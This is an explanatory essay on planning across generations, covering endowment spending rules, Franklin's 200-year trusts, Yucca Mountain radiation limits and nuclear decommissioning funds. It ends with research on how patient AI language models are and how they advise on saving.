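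Yale's spending formula also sets in advance how quickly spending responds to a loss. Each year's budget is 80% of the previous year's spending, adjusted for inflation, plus 20% of what the target rate would give on the endowment's current value. Suppose an endowment of $1 billion pays out $50 million and then loses 30% of its value. A plain 5% rule would cut spending to $35 million at once. Yale's formula, with a 5% target, would cut it to $47 million in the first year and to about $40 million after five, if the endowment stayed at $700 million. Norway's guideline also permits gradual adjustment, but each government decides how gradual. Yale's trustees can change their formula, but they would have to do so openly.

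Trustees do not face elections, but politicians can still tax large endowments. The United States began taxing the investment income of the richest universities in 2017, at 1.4%, and in 2025 Congress raised the top rate to 8%. A university that earns 7% before inflation and pays the top rate loses about 0.56 percentage points of return each year. Unless its trustees spend less, after a century the endowment will be about 40% smaller than it would have been without the tax.

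### Franklin's two trusts

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each in funds meant to last 200 years. The cities were to lend the money to young married tradesmen at 5% interest. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a century. Each city could then spend £100,000 on public works and leave the rest to grow over the second century to about £4 million, which the city and its state would share.

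Franklin's trusts for Boston and Philadelphia both lasted the full 200 years, through the Civil War and the Depression. At the halfway point, they paid for a technical college in Boston and supported a science museum in Philadelphia. In 1990 Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's more than $2 million. Franklin's forecast implied about $18 million each at the exchange rate of his time. Apprenticeships had died out, some borrowers had not repaid, and the managers had to find other uses for the money. Lower returns can also explain a large shortfall, since a fund that earns 4% instead of 5% for 200 years ends up with 15% as much.

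Franklin's trusts had advantages that a national fund lacks. They were too small to be worth raiding to rescue a city in trouble, and the halfway payment gave people living in the 1890s a reason to keep them going. They are also famous because they lasted, and historians would have paid less attention to a bequest that its trustees had spent or lost by 1830. Franklin's success therefore shows that a 200-year trust is possible, but not how often one works.

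## Nuclear waste: safety standards that reach a million years

Spent nuclear fuel needs to stay underground for about 200,000 years, according to *Nuclear Power and Justice between Generations*, Taebi's 2010 thesis on the ethics of nuclear power. That is a thousand times as long as Franklin's trusts lasted. Governments that plan to bury the fuel must decide how much to protect people who will live long after the period covered by any treasury's calculations. They have usually done so by limiting the radiation dose those people may receive. On paper, few government rules give as much weight to people in the distant future.

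### How a dose limit works

A regulator sets the largest dose a person may receive from the waste in a year, and the builder must show that the repository will meet this limit. If the limit never changes, harm in the far future counts as much as harm today, because nobody converts the harm into money.

The best-documented case is Yucca Mountain, a desert ridge about 100 miles from Las Vegas, where the American government planned to bury 70,000 tonnes of waste. To get a licence, the Department of Energy had to simulate how the containers would corrode and how groundwater would carry radioactive material away, then estimate the dose to an imaginary person living like today's residents of the nearby town of Amargosa Valley. The simulations could include changes in climate and geology, but had to assume that society, technology and human biology would stay the same.

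That assumption makes the limit stricter than a zero rate of pure time preference (δ), which still allows a discount when people are getting richer. The dose limit makes no allowance for progress, even for a possible future cure for cancer.

However, a dose limit protects each person without counting how many people are at risk. In *Protecting Human Health*, a chapter of their 1995 advice on Yucca Mountain, the National Academies considered what would happen if all the repository's radioactive carbon escaped into the air over 10,000 years. Each of 12 billion people would receive about 0.0003 millirem a year, compared with 300 from natural sources. If cancer risk is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, the Academies' figures imply about 18,500 deaths over the whole period. The Academies recommended disregarding individual risks this small, partly because such doses might do no harm.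 Someone adding up wellbeing with δ at zero would count the expected deaths.

### The 10,000-year cut-off

In 1992 Congress told the EPA to set limits for Yucca Mountain that were "based upon and consistent with" the Academies' advice. The Academies saw no scientific reason to stop at 10,000 years. They thought the site's geology was predictable for about a million years, and that people might not receive the highest doses for several hundred thousand years. They therefore advised assessing whether the repository would meet the limits when the risk was greatest. They left it to the government to decide whether there was a date after which people no longer needed protection.

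The EPA chose 10,000 years anyway. Its 2001 rule limited the dose during that period to 15 millirem a year, about the dose from six flights across the United States. For later years, the Department of Energy had to calculate and publish the highest dose, but no limit applied. This calculation had as little force as the British one without δ. The EPA argued that longer forecasts were too unreliable for a licensing decision, and that it used the same period for other long-lived hazardous waste. The Department of Energy, which would have to meet the limit, had called a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable".

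Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in July 2004 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2004), struck down the cut-off. The ruling rested mainly on a clause in a 1992 law in which Congress had told the EPA to follow advice that the agency then rejected. The judges said that Congress could authorise a different standard, and they did not hold that distant generations have a right to equal protection.

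The environmental groups had standing to sue partly because one of their members, Ed Goedhart, lived 18 miles from the site. The D.C. Circuit accepted that radiation might not reach his community for thousands of years, but considered the plan to bury waste nearby a sufficient injury. The young Californians who challenged federal discounting in 2026 failed to establish standing. People who live near a repository can go to court, and may also protect those who will live there much later, but a discount rate has no location that would let anyone sue on the same basis.

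### A looser limit for later people

The EPA's next proposal, in 2005, extended the rule to a million years but allowed a much higher dose after the first 10,000.

| Version | First 10,000 years | From 10,000 to 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 rule | 15 millirem a year | No limit |
| 2005 proposal | 15 millirem a year | 350 millirem a year |
| 2008 rule | 15 millirem a year | 100 millirem a year |

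The proposed 350 millirem was the estimated difference in natural radiation between Amargosa Valley and Colorado. The EPA adopted the lower figure in *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008). It also dropped a plan to judge the later period by the median simulated dose, which would have given little weight to a small chance of a very high dose. The rule was the first federal attempt to regulate public health so far into the future, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*. The separate limits on groundwater contamination still end after 10,000 years.

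The second limit gives later people less protection. On the EPA's estimates, someone who received 15 millirem every year for 70 years would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of dying of cancer as a result. At 100 millirem, the chance would be about 1 in 250. If we treat the higher limit as giving later people 15% of the weight of earlier ones, spreading that reduction evenly over 10,000 years would give a discount rate of about 0.02% a year. That rate is tiny by economic standards, but the actual reduction comes all at once, in year 10,000.

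The stricter limit, 15 millirem, covers the first 10,000 years, when the containers are most likely to be intact. The EPA thought it might be impossible for a repository to exceed that limit without also exceeding the 100-millirem limit that applies later. If so, the later limit alone would decide whether a repository passed.

A common limit on a person's total exposure from artificial sources, excluding medical treatment, is 100 millirem. According to the National Academies, countries that had set limits for high-level waste allowed it only 5% to 30% of that limit. The EPA allowed Yucca Mountain the full amount after 10,000 years because there were no other significant sources in the area, which assumes that nobody will build one there for a million years.

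The EPA defended the two limits by arguing that there was no consensus on what people owe distant generations or for how long, and that the forecasts become more uncertain over time. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice many countries follow, had suggested in 2007 that decision-makers could give less weight to doses in the distant future for this reason. But a contaminated well in the year 50,000 would be just as harmful whether or not anyone could have predicted it. A better argument for a looser limit is that a stricter one might lead officials to reject a good site because of errors in the model. The waste would then stay above ground, where it could do more harm to the same people.

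### What the principles require

The looser limit is hard to reconcile with the main international principle, which is that future people should get no less protection than people get today. The National Academies quoted this principle from International Atomic Energy Agency guidance, and an American regulator described the same idea to them in 1993 as a "societal pledge to future generations". The Academies wrote that a uniform limit would meet the principle, but that society might choose "some other expression" of fairness between generations. The EPA relied on those words when it chose two limits.

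The Department of Energy had also asked for advice on how to divide money between projects that help people now and those that help later generations. In response, the National Academy of Public Administration's *Deciding for the Future* (1997) set out four principles. Each generation is a trustee for later ones, and none should deprive its successors of a quality of life comparable to its own. People should avoid actions that threaten irreversible harm unless there is a compelling need. But each generation's main duty is to those now living and those who come next, so a concrete danger today takes priority over a hypothetical one in the distant future.

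This last principle, which the report called a chain of obligation, is much less demanding than a million-year limit. It resembles the priority for "nearest and dearest" that Greaves describes, and it could justify spending money on a leaking tank before a repository. Environmental activists, industry representatives and members of Native American tribes attended the retreat where participants agreed on the principles. Yet *Equity in Waste Management Decisions*, a paper by a participant, criticized the department's managers for not using the report. Three years after the report, Kadak (2000) wrote that decision-making between generations did not yet exist and that officials judged risks unevenly even within one agency.

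### Whether to bury the waste or keep it within reach

Supporters of burial argue that it spares later people the work of guarding the waste. In 1995 a committee of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency warned that future societies might neglect a store that needed constant surveillance. If each 30-year generation had a 99% chance of keeping up the guard, the chance of no lapse would be about 97% over one century but only 3.5% over 10,000 years. The argument is therefore strong against permanent storage but weak against waiting a few decades for a better site or method.

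Sealing the tunnels would also make it difficult for later people to repair a leak, adopt a safer method or recover the usable uranium and plutonium. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, whose work Taebi summarises, objects that burial exposes future generations to great long-term uncertainty. Some engineers therefore favour retrievability, which means designing a repository so that later people can remove the waste. But tunnels that are easy to reopen are also easier for thieves to enter, and someone has to maintain them.

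Delaying a repository's closure removes part of this conflict. The American plan was to leave Yucca Mountain open for decades or even centuries after the first waste arrived, so several generations could have changed their minds. The people who made the final decision to seal it would also have had more evidence about how the containers were holding up.

Another option is to recycle spent fuel, which can reduce the time the remaining waste needs isolation to about 10,000 years. But recycling separates out plutonium, which people can use in weapons, so a policy meant to protect distant generations could make nuclear war more likely in this century. Taebi points out that recycling puts more of the cost and risk on people now and leaves more of the benefit to later generations.

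### Finland and Sweden build, the United States waits

Finland has come closest to putting its principles into practice. On 22 October 2026 its government licensed the waste company Posiva to operate the world's first permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel, 22 years after construction began, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026). The repository is 400 to 450 metres underground on the island of Olkiluoto and can hold 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. The Finnish safety regulator and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

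No waste is in the repository yet. The regulator must still do a final inspection, and Posiva has given no starting date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The company expects to bury canisters until the 2120s, but its licence ends in 2070. A later government will therefore have to renew the commitment, and another will have to ensure the tunnels are properly closed.

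Sweden is further behind. It broke ground on its repository at Forsmark in January 2025, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

In the United States, Congress approved Yucca Mountain in 2002, and the Department of Energy applied for a construction licence in June 2008. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added the million-year limit to its licensing rules in March 2009. But Nevada's opposition has kept Congress from funding further progress since 2010, according to *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026). The government was supposed to start collecting spent fuel from power stations in 1998, but almost 100,000 tonnes are still there.

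Around the time the EPA extended its protection to a million years, the Department of Energy changed its contract for new reactors so that it does not have to collect any fuel from a typical reactor until about 70 years after the reactor opens. The department may also escape liability for missing that date if Congress has failed to act. Bowen and Ponangi expect that future generations will probably have to deal with the waste.

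Longer limits have not gone with faster building. The table shows the national rules as the EPA described them in 2008.

| Country | Main numerical test | What applies later |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Calculated effects for the first 1,000 years | An assessment of several possible futures |
| Finland | 10 millirem a year for at least several thousand years | Limits on the radioactivity released |
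| France | 25 millirem a year for at least 10,000 years | The same figure, as a guide |
| United States | 15 millirem a year for 10,000 years | 100 millirem a year to a million years |

### Why the American standard outlasted the project

The simplest explanation for the million-year limit's survival is that such a distant standard places very little burden on current voters. The limit has been in place since 2008, through several changes of president, while the 2% discount rate for American regulations lasted less than 15 months. The discount rate affected rules that companies would soon have to obey. Nobody has had to meet the Yucca Mountain limit, so no company or government department has gained much by attacking it.

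The Department of Energy resisted a longer limit because it would make a licence harder to get, and opponents of the repository wanted one for much the same reason. After the 2004 ruling, Nevada's attorney general said Yucca Mountain was "stopped in its tracks", according to Physics Today's *Court rules against 10 000 year radiation safety standard at Yucca Mountain*. The energy secretary was also pleased, because the judges had rejected every challenge to the choice of site. Nevada had an immediate reason to defend people living 500,000 years from now, since their safety was an argument against a project its residents did not want.

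A government that cared consistently about the far future would also worry about other poisons. Arsenic and mercury never decay, but the EPA used a period of 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous waste. Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Waste and the Distant Future* argues that a sound policy on radioactive waste must consider how the government regulates all hazardous waste. The million-year limit may reflect a particular fear of radiation as much as concern for the far future.

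A repository places an immediate burden on one community. In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the only candidate site, although the state has no nuclear power stations, and in 2002 it overrode the governor's veto. The Finnish and Swedish governments needed the agreement of local councils, and got it in places that already had reactors, where moving the waste underground also deals with a danger residents already live beside. The United States has opened one deep repository, for waste from nuclear weapons work, near a town in New Mexico that supported it. These few cases suggest that local consent matters more than the length of a standard, although Finland and Sweden are also small countries with unusually trusted governments.

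Delaying a repository does little visible harm because steel and concrete casks can hold spent fuel safely for decades. Each government is therefore tempted to leave the job to its successor, much as the parents in Phelps and Pollak's model leave the sacrifice to their children. The D.C. Circuit (2012) ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider what would happen if nobody ever built a repository. The commission's study, published two years later, assumed that people would keep guarding the waste indefinitely and replace the casks about once a century. Regulators would not let the builders of Yucca Mountain rely on future guarding and upkeep to keep their repository safe.

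## Nuclear waste: setting money aside for the cost

Most of the cost of handling a reactor's waste comes due after the reactor has stopped earning money, when its owner may no longer exist. Several governments have therefore made nuclear companies or their customers pay in advance. How much they pay depends heavily on the return that officials expect the money to earn.

Suppose disposal will cost €10 billion in 80 years, at today's prices. The table shows how much someone must set aside now at three assumed returns, and what each sum would grow to if it earned only 1%.

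| Assumed yearly return after inflation | Needed today | Value in 80 years if the return is only 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €4.5 billion | €10 billion |
| 2% | €2.1 billion | €4.5 billion |
| 3.7% | €0.55 billion | €1.2 billion |

Officials who assume a 3.7% return let the present generation pay about an eighth of what it would pay at 1%. If the fund then earns only 1%, people in 80 years will have to find another €8.8 billion, and nobody will be sure of the mistake for decades. A government could choose 3.7% because it expects high returns or because it wants to leave the bill to its successors. The rate alone doesn't show which, so it helps to know who has promised to cover a shortfall.

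### A 1% rule for uranium mills

One of the most cautious assumptions about returns is in an American rule from 1980. Uranium mills leave behind heaps of sandy waste, called tailings, that stay radioactive for hundreds of thousands of years. Before a mill's owner can give up its licence, it must make a single payment towards inspecting the site forever. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a payment large enough for the interest to cover the yearly cost, assuming a return of 1% after inflation.

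The commission's minimum is $250,000 in 1978 prices, which yields $2,500 a year at 1%. If the rule assumed 3.7%, an owner could provide the same income with $68,000. Reactor owners who pay in advance for dismantling a reactor may assume a higher return, up to 2% and in some cases more, according to the copy of the federal rules on CustomsMobile.

The commission has kept the 1% figure through large swings in interest rates. In the early 1980s safe American bonds yielded far more than 1% after inflation, so mill owners could have complained that they were paying too much. In 2012, and again in 2020 and 2021, even long-dated inflation-protected bonds yielded less than 1%.

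The rule makes the owner pay on cautious terms, but the money normally goes into the general treasury, so no fund balance shows whether the payments have covered the costs. The Department of Energy looks after the sites with money that Congress votes each year, so their care depends on every later Congress. At today's prices the minimum payment yields roughly $12,500 a year, which would cover little of the cost of repairing an eroded cover or treating contaminated groundwater.

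### An American fund without a repository

The United States also collected money for the spent fuel it hoped to bury at Yucca Mountain. From 1983, power companies paid a tenth of a cent into the Nuclear Waste Fund for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold, and passed the cost on to their customers. The fee brought in about $750 million a year. The government never raised it, although prices more than doubled over the next three decades.

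By law, the energy secretary had to check each year whether the fee was too high or too low. For its 2013 review, the US Department of Energy modelled the fund under several combinations of cost, inflation and interest rates. The results ranged from a deficit of about $2 trillion to a surplus of $4.9 trillion. Compound growth helps explain why the range was so wide. The fund then held about $30 billion, which would grow in a century to $217 billion at 2% a year and to $1.5 trillion at 4%.

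The D.C. Circuit called the range "absolutely useless" for deciding whether the fee was adequate. The department had abandoned Yucca Mountain and could not say what it would build instead, so the judges ordered the secretary to propose a fee of zero. Power companies stopped paying in May 2014. They have since produced twelve more years of waste and avoided roughly $9 billion in fees, although nobody has shown that the fund already holds enough to pay for disposal.

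The fund now holds more than $40 billion, all of it in federal bonds. The government spent the cash as it came in and owes the money to itself. To redeem the bonds and pay for a repository, Congress will have to raise taxes, borrow or cut other spending. The fee helped later generations only to the extent that it led earlier Congresses to borrow less, and no one can observe whether it did.

Taxpayers are paying for the delay. Power companies sued when the government missed its 1998 deadline for collecting their spent fuel. The government has paid them more than $10 billion in damages for the cost of storing the fuel, and it expects to owe tens of billions more. The payments come from a general account for legal judgments, because an appeals court ruled in 2002 that the Waste Fund could not cover them. As a result, the fund meant to pay for removing the waste keeps growing.

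### Germany's single payment

In 2017 Germany's nuclear companies made one-time payments totalling around €24.1 billion to KENFO, a public foundation. In return, the government took over their duty to pay for storing and disposing of the waste. The companies still have to dismantle their own power stations.

The law does not provide for any further payments into the foundation, according to the investors' profile *Kenfo (German Nuclear Waste Management Fund)*. The companies paid a surcharge of about 35% to end their liability, but over 80 years this makes up for annual returns that fall short of the forecast by at most 0.4 percentage points. German taxpayers carry the risk of any larger shortfall.

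KENFO aims to earn 3.7% a year after inflation, according to Net Zero Investor's *Germany's nuclear legacy*. Even a fund that meets such a target can fall short if the cost of the work rises faster than other prices. If repository construction costs rise 2% a year faster, the €10 billion job in the first example requires setting aside €2.7 billion today instead of €0.55 billion.

The payment was also based on a timetable that soon slipped. In 2015, consultants estimated the costs for a repository at Gorleben, a site the government has since ruled out, and assumed the repository would be sealed by 2098. The government had hoped to choose a site by 2031, but later official estimates put the choice at 2046 or even 2068.

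Delaying a repository has two opposite effects on the fund. The money has longer to grow before the largest bills arrive, but the fund must also pay for guarding and maintaining the waste in the meantime. Suppose a €10 billion repository, due in 50 years, is delayed by 15 years, and each extra year of storage costs €200 million.

| Value today | Return of 3.7% | Return of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from building the repository later | €0.68 billion | €0.84 billion |
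| Cost of 15 more years of storage | €0.37 billion | €1.69 billion |
| Net effect of the delay | €0.31 billion cheaper | €0.84 billion dearer |

The delay adds €3 billion to the total bill in both cases, but at 3.7% it looks like a saving. An optimistic forecast therefore weakens the financial case for finishing on time.

In simulations that allow for a range of delays, KENFO would need a return several percentage points above its 3.7% target to stay solvent. If it earned less, the government would have to add a lump sum, which the companies' payment was supposed to prevent.

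KENFO's recent results have been better. It far exceeded its initial targets in 2024, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *No reason to be afraid of the capital markets*, an opinion column arguing that the German state should invest more in this way. Private Equity Wire's *Germany's Kenfo to up private markets allocation to 30%* puts the fund's assets at more than €28 billion. But one good year is little evidence about the next 80, and the fund is already making large payments, which came to €805 million in 2024. A return of 3.7% on €28 billion is about €1.04 billion, so payments at that level would use more than three-quarters of the return before digging for a repository begins.

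### Britain's fund and its guarantee

Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund is newer than the American one but has already needed rescuing more than once. The government created it in 1996, when it privatised British Energy, the owner of eight nuclear power stations. According to the fund's *History*, the company and the fund were meant to cover all the costs between them. The fund started with an endowment of about £0.2 billion.

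Within nine years British Energy was in financial difficulty. The government restructured it in 2005, took over some of its liabilities and promised to pay if the fund ran short. The fund also received a claim on the company and raised £6.7 billion by selling the resulting shares in 2007 and 2009. The government still had to add £5.1 billion in 2020, mainly because removing fuel from the reactors would cost more than expected, and another £5.6 billion in 2022.

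The second payment was needed mainly because ministers raised corporation tax. The fund pays this tax on its investment income, so the rise increased the shortfall that ministers had promised to cover. Some of the £5.6 billion will eventually return to the Treasury as tax. At a hearing of the Public Accounts Committee (2022), the group of MPs that examines government spending, the acting chair said auditors thought the fund would probably need still more public money.

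By March 2025 the Nuclear Liabilities Fund held £20.7 billion, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025* (2025). Clearing the sites will take more than a century after the last reactor closes. Yet about £16 billion of the total was on deposit in the National Loans Fund, the government's own account, according to the fund's summary of its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025). Only a little over £4 billion was in outside investments such as property, infrastructure and shares.

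This division held down the fund's returns. The fund earned 3.6% a year over the five years to March 2025, against the 4.8% it needed to meet its liabilities in full. Consumer prices rose faster than that 3.6%, so the money lost purchasing power. The outside investments earned 7.7% a year. In the latest year the fund as a whole beat its target for the first time, because interest rates on the government deposit had risen.

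### The decision to stop pre-funding

In November 2025 the British government decided to stop setting money aside for these decommissioning costs, though it must still pay them when they fall due. HM Treasury's *Budget 2025* (2025) announced the decision in a few lines of a passage about making better use of public assets. The government made the same decision about the pension scheme for Atomic Weapons Establishment staff, and expected the two changes to raise £2 billion from asset sales.

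HM Treasury's *Balance Sheet Framework* (2026) explains the reasoning. Money in a fund has an opportunity cost, because the government could use it for something that benefits society more. Officials can manage a future bill more efficiently alongside the state's other debts and pay it out of taxes when it falls due. A separate fund makes sense if it moves risk away from taxpayers, for instance onto an industry that must pay more if the money runs short. If taxpayers carry all the risk anyway, the Treasury thinks the government should not hold assets against the liability.

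The same document gives nuclear decommissioning as an example of a cost that may deserve a fund, since a fund makes the polluter pay. But it also lists an explicit government guarantee as one sign that taxpayers carry all the risk. Britain's fund has had such a guarantee since 2005. Ministers gave it to protect the clean-up from a failing company, but it became a reason to stop saving for the clean-up.

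The following summer, on 6 July 2026, the Public Accounts Committee wrote to the most senior officials at the Treasury and the energy department about "the decision to no longer pre-fund decommissioning" (*Letter to the Permanent Secretary at HM Treasury and the Permanent Secretary*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the fund has continued to pay decommissioning costs. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with the energy secretary and the public bodies that will dismantle most of the stations, and the first station, Hunterston B, was transferred to the government on 1 April. By then the fund had paid about £2.8 billion, according to the Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Hunterston B becomes first UK AGR site to transfer to government* (2026). Its managers planned to pay the early bills from the government deposit and leave the outside investments to grow. They projected that those investments would cover all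 costs from the 2050s to the 2120s.

That projection, like any other, depends on the assumed return. At the managers' target of 7.3% a year before inflation, £4 billion would grow to £23 billion in 25 years, but at 5% it would grow to only £13.5 billion.

### Whether a state that can borrow needs a fund

The Treasury's argument is strong for the £16 billion on deposit. The government owes this money to a fund whose losses it has promised to cover, so cancelling the deposit would remove a debt from one public account and an asset from another. Later taxpayers would face the same bills, and the government would owe the same amount to lenders outside government. The same criticism applies to the American fund's bonds.

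The outside investments are different because selling them gives up a real asset. Suppose the government sells £1 billion of them and borrows £1 billion less. At a real interest rate of 2.2%, the saving is worth £1.9 billion after 30 years. If the government had kept the investments and they earned 5% after inflation, they would be worth £4.3 billion. The extra return is a reward for risk, and taxpayers would bear any loss. A government that thinks the risk worthwhile can hold shares even if it has no old reactors to pay for, so the comparison is a stronger argument for public investment than for a separate nuclear fund.

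Selling the assets could also benefit later generations if the government put the proceeds into something more valuable to them, such as research or flood defences, but it made no such commitment in the Budget.

A ring-fenced fund adds some protection from annual budgets. The Nuclear Liabilities Fund's *Our purpose* describes the benefit as certainty that money will be available for the work. Britain's older sites, including Sellafield, have no such protection. DESNZ's *Statement of Nuclear Decommissioning Funding Account 2025-26* (2026) records that their owner, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, draws its public money from the government's general account.

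Cuts to such a budget can raise the eventual bill. About 40% of yearly spending on one group of old power stations goes on maintaining, running and guarding them, according to Prospect's *Nuclear decommissioning funding*. If a government halts the dismantling for a year, it still pays that 40%, and the delay adds another year of the same costs at the end. Prospect is a trade union whose members do this work, so it has an interest in steady budgets, but the figure comes from evidence the authority gave to Parliament.

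The same union, Prospect, used the Treasury's reasoning to argue that the government should also stop pre-funding a pension scheme for nuclear workers. Its letter to the authority, *Outcome of the latest actuarial valuation of the CNPP* (2026), proposed moving some members into an unfunded scheme with better benefits, and pointed out that this would improve the public finances over the official forecast period. An unfunded scheme brings in contributions now and pays most of the pensions later. Ministers who judge a change by its effect over five years will therefore tend to find unfunded promises attractive, even when they cost more in the end.

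Britain still requires the builders of new reactors to save in advance. According to a statement to the UK Parliament, the aim is to make it a "remote" possibility that taxpayers will have to pay for decommissioning. At Sizewell C, a power station under construction, electricity customers will contribute through their bills. But the Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026) points out that taxpayers will cover any final shortfall. The station should open around 2039 and run for at least 60 years, so governments will have most of a century to reconsider the arrangement.

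### How a liability can change when the work does not

Without a fund, the main public record of what later taxpayers owe is an estimate in the government's accounts. Accountants convert the expected costs into a present value, using discount rates that the Treasury bases on government bond yields. These rates are separate from the 3.5% rate that officials used to appraise projects. When bond yields change, so does the reported liability. For Britain's old nuclear sites, this has changed the figure by tens of billions of pounds in a single year.

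The long timetable makes the estimate very sensitive. Suppose a clean-up will cost £1 billion a year, at today's prices, for 120 years.

| Accounting rate after inflation | Reported liability |
|---|---|
| 2% | £45 billion |
| 0.5% | £90 billion |
| −0.5% | £165 billion |

The last figure is larger than the £120 billion that the work will cost in total. Britain used negative rates for much of the 2010s, when real bond yields were below zero. A rise in the rate a few years later could then have halved the liability, even if no waste had been cleaned up.

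Other changes do reflect the cleanup work itself. The energy department increased its nuclear provisions by £29 billion in 2025–26 after a thorough review of Sellafield, according to Beyond the Vote's *Department for Energy Security and Net Zero Supplementary Estimate Memorandum 2025-26* (2026). Readers who see only the total cannot tell such an increase from one that the bond market caused. A year-by-year list of undiscounted payments, like the one Freeman and Groom proposed for appraisals, would separate the two.

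### Correcting the forecast along the way

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency argues that governments should worry less about finding the correct discount rate and more about revising their plans. Nobody can forecast returns or costs over 80 years, but officials can compare the fund with the latest estimates every few years and change the contributions.

Correcting a shortfall early costs much less than correcting it late. Take a fund that starts with €0.55 billion, is expected to earn 3.7% a year and must pay out €10 billion in 80 years. If it earns only 1% a year in its first decade, it will be about €0.18 billion behind schedule, and adding that amount would put it back on course if returns then recovered. If officials instead conclude that they can expect only 1% from then on, they need to add €4.4 billion at once, which is half the shortfall in year 80 if nobody acted.

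Officials can also use regular reviews to assume higher returns and so avoid asking for money. Fixing a cautious rate of return in the rules, as the American mill rule does, makes this harder. The two methods can work together if the rules limit the assumed return and the reviews deal with costs and timetables.

Neither method works once there is no one left to charge. A company can pay more while its reactors are running, but most of the uncertainty about disposal will remain long after they close. Germany released its companies from further payments in 2017, before it had chosen a disposal site. The United States could still restore its fee, but as reactors close, fewer customers will be left to pay it.

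## AI systems and AI companies: evidence on patience so far

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and Britain report using language models for financial guidance. A language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. If finance ministries and fund trustees also come to rely on such systems, any tendency in the models to favour earlier or later rewards could affect what these institutions build and save. Researchers have begun to measure this tendency, mostly with tests that psychologists and economists designed for people.

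### Money now or more money later

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum at which a model would be equally likely to choose either option. If that sum is $1,600 for a one-year delay, the model values a dollar received in a year at 62.5 cents today. Plotting these values against the delay gives a discount curve.

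The discount curve for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was close to a hyperbola, in which $1 due in t years is worth $1 / (1 + kt) today. For example, if k is 0.6, a dollar due in one year is worth 62.5 cents today, and a dollar due in five years is worth 25 cents. The discount rate falls from 60% in the first year to 15% in the sixth.

Hyperbolic curves fitted larger models' choices better, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign that these models place considerable weight on the future. But a very impatient model, with a high k, also has a hyperbolic curve, so the shape alone isn't evidence of patience. Strotz showed that a discount rate that falls with delay leads planners to reverse their plans. Jackson and Yariv found the same pattern in groups that average the preferences of patient and impatient members. A model that has learned from the writing of millions of people might discount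 this way for a similar reason, although the experiment did not test that.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) is a better source on how patient models are. It reports how several models answered a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a small sum today and a larger one days or months later. The last column below extends each fitted curve to one year.

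| Respondents | k per day | Value today of $100 due in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) | 0.0016 | $63 |
| Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model | 0.0025 | $52 |
| People in an earlier study | 0.013 | $17 |
| Heroin patients in the same study | 0.025 | $10 |

On this test, the models are several times as patient as people. However, someone who values $100 in a year at $63 wants 58% annual interest, while even the British Treasury's highest official rate was 10%. Claude and Gemini probably have identical scores because the test's 27 questions can give only a rough estimate.

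Earlier models looked less patient than people. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) found this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 prioritized getting the money early over everything else. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) gave models a choice between $1,000 after a delay of up to 50 years and a smaller sum immediately. Every model that understood the task well enough to be included discounted more steeply than people do. Yet *Right vs. Right* (2024) found that models favoured long-term over short-term interests about 84% of the time in moral dilemmas. These tests differ too much to show that newer models have become more patient.

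### Saving advice with a negative rate

Choukhmane and colleagues came closest to measuring pure time preference (δ). They asked 1,000 Americans to write requests for advice on spending, saving and investing, and gave these to GPT-5.2 along with the details of simulated people. Each simulated person followed the advice every year for life. The researchers then worked out what δ would make a rational saver behave that way.

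| Model and type of request | Implied δ | Weight of wellbeing at 60 compared with 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, ordinary requests | −3.3% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary requests | −5.1% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, ordinary requests | −3.1% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed request by the researchers | 1.0% | 0.74 |

The models therefore answered ordinary requests with advice suited to someone who cares more about their old age than their youth. It may compensate for people's tendency to save less than they intend, as Choukhmane and colleagues suggest, or allow for money left to heirs. Rules of thumb probably explain much of the advice. Nearly a third of GPT-5.2's recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and over 98% of its recommended retirement withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a popular limit among financial advisers. A model that gave Norway's government the same 4% rule would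 recommend withdrawing more than the country's own guideline allows.

Replacing the ordinary requests with a detailed one changed δ by more than four percentage points. That is larger than the difference between Stern's and Nordhaus's values, which was less than three points.

### Wording, language and assigned roles

The order in which two options are presented can determine which one a model chooses. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a sum from $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option when the question set no deadline.

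| Model | Six-month option listed first | Ten-year option listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |

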